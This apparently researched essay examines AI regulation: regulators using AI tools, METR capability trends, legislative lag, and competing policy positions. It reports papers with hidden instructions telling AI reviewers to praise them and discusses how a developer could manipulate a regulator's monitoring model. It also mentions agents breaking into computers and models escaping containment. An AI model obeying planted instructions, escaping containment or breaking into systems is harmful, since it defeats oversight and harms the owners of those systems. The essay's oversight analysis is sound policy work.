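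A California bill from 2025, SB 813, proposed a milder version. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified developers, who would have gained some protection from lawsuits in return. The bill did not pass that year.

### Regulators that use AI themselves

Officials can also keep up by using AI in their own work. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. The agency said it was using Elsa to summarise reports of side effects, speed up reviews of trial plans and identify which sites to inspect first. A month later CNN reported that employees had complained that Elsa made up studies and misrepresented real ones. The FDA said staff did not have to use it.

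The FDA's Elsa reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude. This wasn't a conflict of interest because the FDA doesn't regulate Anthropic, but an AI regulator using the same tool would be checking Anthropic with Anthropic's own product. Regulators will still be strongly tempted to use such tools, because a unit of 36 people cannot read every transcript from thousands of test runs, while a model could search them within hours and flag each attempt to leave the test environment.

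The model might miss violations that the regulator needs to find. If it misses 10% of them, adding a second model that also misses 10% but makes unrelated mistakes would cut the share that both miss to 1%. Adding another copy of the same model might leave the share close to 10%. Models from different developers probably fall in between, since Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as their abilities grew. A model may also rate its own writing too highly. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could often recognise their own writing and tended to score it more highly than human judges did.

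A developer could also manipulate the regulator's AI tool. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them, some in white text that human readers would not notice. A developer could hide similar instructions in a safety report. If the regulator used the developer's model over the internet, the developer might also see officials' questions or cut off their access during a dispute.

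A regulator can avoid the last two problems by running an open model on its own computers, though that model will be some months behind the ones it is checking. Officials can measure what the model misses by planting known violations among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. They would still need to read a random sample themselves, because the model might catch the planted violations but miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

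## Whether regulation can keep pace with AI progress

A regulator that can search thousands of transcripts in an hour still works under laws that took years to pass. According to a common argument, this dooms AI regulation, or at least detailed rules. It runs as follows:

1. AI abilities grow quickly.
2. Making a law and applying it takes years.
3. Rules written for today's systems fit tomorrow's badly.
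4. So regulation will be missing or wrong when it matters most.

### Two older versions

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

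Collingridge advised governments to expect mistakes and to prefer decisions and technologies they could easily reverse. Some AI releases are much easier to reverse than others. Anthropic switched off two closed models for everyone in June 2026, but no developer can recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights.

In a 2011 book, the American law professor Gary Marchant described the growing gap between emerging technologies and the law as the "pacing problem". He attributed it to laws that assume the technology that existed when they were passed, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower.

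Collingridge's problem is that regulators know too little, and Marchant's is that they act too slowly. Faster procedures help with the delay, but a government that adopts them without learning more will just make its mistakes sooner. Better testing and incident reports help with the lack of knowledge, which would be a problem even for a parliament that could legislate overnight.

### How fast AI is improving

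The best-known measure of speed is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

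P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not succeed half the time on every two-hour task. The horizon also doesn't mean that GPT-5 could work alone for that long. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people in the comparison were new to the task, so they worked more slowly than someone who knows the project.

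In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days (roughly six and a half months) over the whole record, and every 130.8 days (just over four months) since 2023. The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling times by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

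The newest models are too capable for the old tasks to measure reliably. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Projecting GPT-5's time horizon forward to December 2026 gives about 11 hours if it doubles every seven months and 37 hours if it doubles every four. Because 37 hours is well above the 16-hour limit, the old tasks couldn't show whether the faster trend had held.

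*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on the tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. An overstretched regulator can use AI to read its transcripts but shouldn't yet expect it to design new tests.

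*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), argues most directly against the first premise. It compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research work. A horizon here is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

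If that gap stayed constant, it would give regulators about 20 more months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at the faster rate, but it would not change the trend. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If that continues, legislators have more time than one would expect from the benchmarks. The argument is less reassuring about hacking, where success is easy to check automatically and where British government testers saw models go from failing to solving their hardest network within months.

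### The break in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

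In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 50%, a year of progress at the old rate would raise that to 51%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 58%.

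This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although almost three years separated them. GPT-5.2 was a far better model, but nearly all of the improvement came from later training. The losses therefore understate how fast AI was improving in the slow period before the break. Mowshowitz also relays two doubts about the measurement, that the sample of code was small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into pieces.

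In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw suggests a mundane explanation for the break, which is that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the recent speed comes from that backlog, and the rate should fall again. Two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers addressed this discrepancy in a note of 5 December, offering the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

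The cause of the acceleration matters more to lawmakers than its exact size, because if AI is speeding up AI research, the doubling time will keep shrinking. METR investigated this at Anthropic with access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change.

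Others point to an older cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's ongoing thread, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, at different times. On this view, Anthropic got its gain from reasoning models about a year after OpenAI did.

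Outsiders can't settle this dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and describes what is missing. A legislature deciding whether a two-year process is too slow needs to know which explanation is right, and it would currently have to rely on METR's judgment or subpoena the company.

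### Measuring the lag

If a law takes *L* months and the measured ability doubles every *D* months, the ability grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

The table applies this to four laws, using METR's two doubling times rounded to seven and four months.

| Law and period | Lag | Growth at a seven-month doubling | Growth at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: proposal (April 2021) to enforcement against general-purpose models (August 2026) | 63 months | 512 times | About 55,000 times |
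| New York's RAISE Act: introduction (March 2025) to force (January 2027) | 22 months | 9 times | 45 times |
| California's SB 53: introduction (January 2025) to force (January 2026) | 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| China's generative AI rules: draft (April 2023) to force (August 2023) | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |

The figure of 55,000 is too high, since METR finds the four-month rate only from 2023. With seven-month doublings until the end of 2022 and four-month doublings after that, the AI Act's factor is about 12,500. Small errors in the doubling time also compound over so long a period. A doubling time 10% longer than four months would lower 55,000 to 20,000, and one 10% shorter would raise it to 185,000. These figures are therefore reliable only as rough estimates.

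The lags depend on the starting date. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This supports the third premise, because the original draft missed the technology that soon mattered most, but it also shows that a bill can change before it passes. The EU's lag is 38 months if counted from June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its position. California's lag rises from 12 months to 23 if counted from February 2024, when the same senator introduced an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

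Some of the delay is also deliberate. The AI Act entered into force after 39 months, and the other two years were waiting periods that legislators built in so that developers would have a code of practice to follow and the AI Office could hire staff. Without those periods, growth at a four-month doubling time would have been about 860-fold instead of 55,000-fold.

Acceleration hurts quick legislatures too. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, California's 12 months would cover a 64-fold increase.

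### Why task length isn't danger

The danger from an AI model depends on its capabilities, but also on who can use it, what safeguards it has, and how well its targets defend themselves. For example, a bank that patches its software faster can be safer from a stronger model than it was from a weaker one. Doubling the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, from one hour to two, does not make it twice as likely to start an epidemic. Likewise, the growth in capabilities while the EU legislated does not mean that AI became 512 times more dangerous.

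Danger may also rise in steps. A 20-hour attack on a company network is useless to a criminal if the model always gets stuck in the tenth hour. One more doubling in the length of task the model can complete might make the attack succeed, and the next might add little, because the criminal already has the data. A regulator therefore needs to know when a model is about to reach such a step, which it can't work out from an average growth rate.

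The regulator's work doesn't grow 512-fold either. A model that can work for a week may take longer to test than one that can work for an hour, but the regulator is still dealing with the same developer, and asking who can copy the model's weights takes no longer.

### Rules that age slowly

How long a rule lasts depends on what it regulates. Suppose a rule requires a hacking test that stays useful until models can do tasks ten times as long. That takes about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months if task length doubles every seven months and 13 if it doubles every four. The AI Act took far longer than that to pass, so a test written into its first draft would have been obsolete before anyone could enforce it.

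A duty on a company can last much longer. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which covers the risks from warehouse robots even though the Act doesn't mention them. A duty to report any agent that breaks into someone else's computer, or to keep records of who can use an unreleased model, would also apply to systems that nobody has designed yet.

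This is the best objection to the third premise, but deciding what is reasonable for a new model takes competent staff and perhaps years in court. Developers also get less warning of what the law requires than they would from a specific test.

General laws can still go out of date at the limits of their scope, as the dispute over whether the AI Act covers tests before release shows. Legislators who want a law to last should probably worry less about how it describes the technology and more about which companies and activities it covers.

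### Governments that act within days

Regulators can act quickly when they don't need a new law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used existing export controls to take two frontier models offline with a single letter. Legislatures can also pass laws quickly. In 2020 the European Commission proposed to exempt trials of Covid-19 treatments and vaccines from some rules on genetically modified organisms, and the exemption became law four weeks later.

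Both examples have limits. The vaccine law removed an obstacle that hardly anyone defended, whereas a law that lets officials stop a profitable model will have well-funded opponents. The Commerce Department had to use a power written for another purpose, and export controls don't require anyone to contain a model.

Speed also depends on whether officials know about a problem. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal breach 84 days after it happened, and no emergency power would have helped in the meantime. The European inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic was still at the stage of written questions in early December, four months after the Commission gained its powers.

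The claim that regulation cannot keep pace with AI progress therefore holds for new statutes, but it is weak for a regulator that already has broad powers and good information. This makes it an odd argument against creating such a regulator, since a government that waits until it needs one faces the longest lag.

### Slowing the technology instead

In the formula, doubling *D*, the time AI takes to improve, reduces the gap as much as halving *L*, the time a law takes. With a 12-month lag, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight would cut the growth from 8 times to 2.8 times.

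Leading developers now discuss setting limits on AI development themselves. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight.

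Regulators could set a limit of this kind without predicting which abilities will be dangerous. It would apply during training, earlier than most laws do. It would also measure a model more directly than a compute threshold does, because more efficient training would count towards the limit.

Kaplan sees three drawbacks that a complete system would have to address, and stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. This gap is serious because a limit on loss would have captured little of the nearly three years of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A company that reached the limit could shift its computing budget to later training and keep making progress. Loss figures are also hard to compare across companies, because they depend on the text used and how a model divides it.

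Those problems have partial solutions. A government tester could hold a secret set of texts, run every developer's unfinished model on it, and combine the results with tests of the finished model. But this requires access to models during training, which no regulator yet routinely has. Until regulators get that access, companies would be checking their own compliance with a limit that costs them money, without knowing whether their competitors were doing the same.

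### The price of acting early

The car also illustrates the other side of Collingridge's dilemma. A mistaken early rule may last for decades because repealing it is nobody's priority. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. The rule made some sense for heavy steam engines among horses, but it also applied to the first light motor cars until Parliament exempted them in 1896.

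Early rules can also protect companies that are already large. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% within a week. The law had made every vendor a legal risk and larger vendors seemed safer, so websites tended to drop the smaller ones, and the market became about 17% more concentrated.

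Something similar could happen with frontier AI if hospitals and banks bought only from developers with a long record of audits. The current laws limit this danger by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties. The danger is greater with licensing, because an established developer could help write a test that suits its own methods.

Waiting carries a similar risk, though, because companies also become entrenched without rules. Once thousands of businesses depend on an AI agent, an order to withdraw it will hurt them, and the developer can cite that harm to oppose the order. The better response to the risk of early mistakes is to make rules easy to change, by letting regulators adjust thresholds or by setting expiry dates, and to begin with duties that produce information. A government loses little if it has to drop a reporting duty that proves useless.

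### If one country slows down

Another objection is that regulation, even if it could keep up, would only move the work elsewhere. On this view, if American developers had to wait, Chinese developers would take the lead, and the world would get the same models from companies that American regulators can't reach. The objection makes sense for some rules but not others, as a simple calculation shows.

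Suppose one country's developers are six months ahead of their rivals and everyone's AI capabilities double every four months. A review that delays every launch by a month cuts the lead to five months, but later reviews don't cut it further unless developers wait for each review to end before starting the next model. A rule that slows progress itself keeps shrinking the lead. If the leaders' doubling time rises to five months while their rivals' stays at four, the six-month lead, worth 1.5 doublings, is gone in 30 months.

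The second case assumes that the rivals don't depend on the leaders. But rivals can copy published methods and train on a leading model's answers, so slowing the leaders may also slow the rivals, though nobody knows by how much.

China's experience is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection. Its filing system makes developers wait before they open a chatbot to the public, yet the country still produces some of the strongest open models. But developers can train their next model during the wait, so the example shows only that a country can have both pre-release review and a competitive industry.

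Moving abroad does not by itself free a developer from rules tied to market access. A developer that moves from California to Singapore still has to follow the EU's AI Act to sell to Europeans. But it could avoid the rules for its best models by keeping them in-house.

Governments could reduce the pressure by acting together. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU, having failed to win over President Trump, has renewed its push for a global AI pact. The renewed push follows American midterm elections in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU had warned that fierce competition was causing powerful models to be released without enough safety testing. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Three non-profit groups want the EU to back an international Technology Stability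 Board for AI, which Canada proposed. Sunstein would let an American commission coordinate and exchange information with its foreign counterparts, in consultation with the Secretary of State and others.

An information-sharing arrangement between governments looks achievable, since both have a reason to talk when an agent from one country breaks into a server in the other. A joint limit on development would be much harder, because each side would need to verify what the other was training. That difficulty is a fair argument against a unilateral pause, but a poor one against making a company report that its agent has hacked someone, since reporting barely slows development.

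### Four positions and how to test them

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what governments should do. Their positions imply different predictions, some of which could be tested within a year or two.

Supporters of light federal rules think developers know the most about their models and can correct mistakes fastest. The White House accord, which Londono welcomed, will test this. If they are right, the auditors that companies hire this winter will find weak containment, the companies will fix it, and escapes will become rarer without any fines. It would be strong evidence against their view if a second escape happened through a weakness an auditor had already reported, or if nobody outside the companies saw the audit results. OpenAI and Anthropic both had voluntary safety frameworks when their incidents happened, which is a bad sign, although the accord promises more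 outside checking than those frameworks did.

The American Enterprise Institute's case for disclosure first rests most directly on the pacing argument. Supporters expect outsiders to catch broken promises and legislators to use what they learn to write better laws. A watchdog group's complaint in February about OpenAI's framework fits the first expectation. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic are a problem for the whole approach, because the company couldn't publish the most important evidence without helping its competitors. Disclosure will have failed as a first step if California and New York collect reports for two years and neither changes its rules, or if the next serious incident involves a risk that appeared in none of the reports.

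Sunstein's strong commission would demand the confidential evidence and act on it. American agencies have a discouraging record on speed, though the commission's supporters expect an expert agency to write binding rules faster than Congress can. A 2009 Government Accountability Office study of 16 rules found that they had taken about four years on average. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 4,000-fold in that time. The commission's main advantage would be its emergency orders, which could take effect in days. The case for it would be much weaker if it issued none in its first two years, or if courts struck down the first few.

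Those who want a pause or a ban think that none of these bodies can catch up. Mowshowitz, who finds the outlook grim, lists stopping the developers among the options. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which gives this view some support. If they are right, each generation of models will be harder to monitor and contain than the last. It would count heavily against their view if containment improved as fast as ability over several generations, or if there were signs that restricted work was continuing in secret or abroad.

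A ban also needs a statute, so it would face the same delay as other regulation. If Sanders and Casar reintroduced their bill as soon as it lapses in January, it would take effect around January 2028 at SB 53's pace, or in April 2032 at the AI Act's pace.
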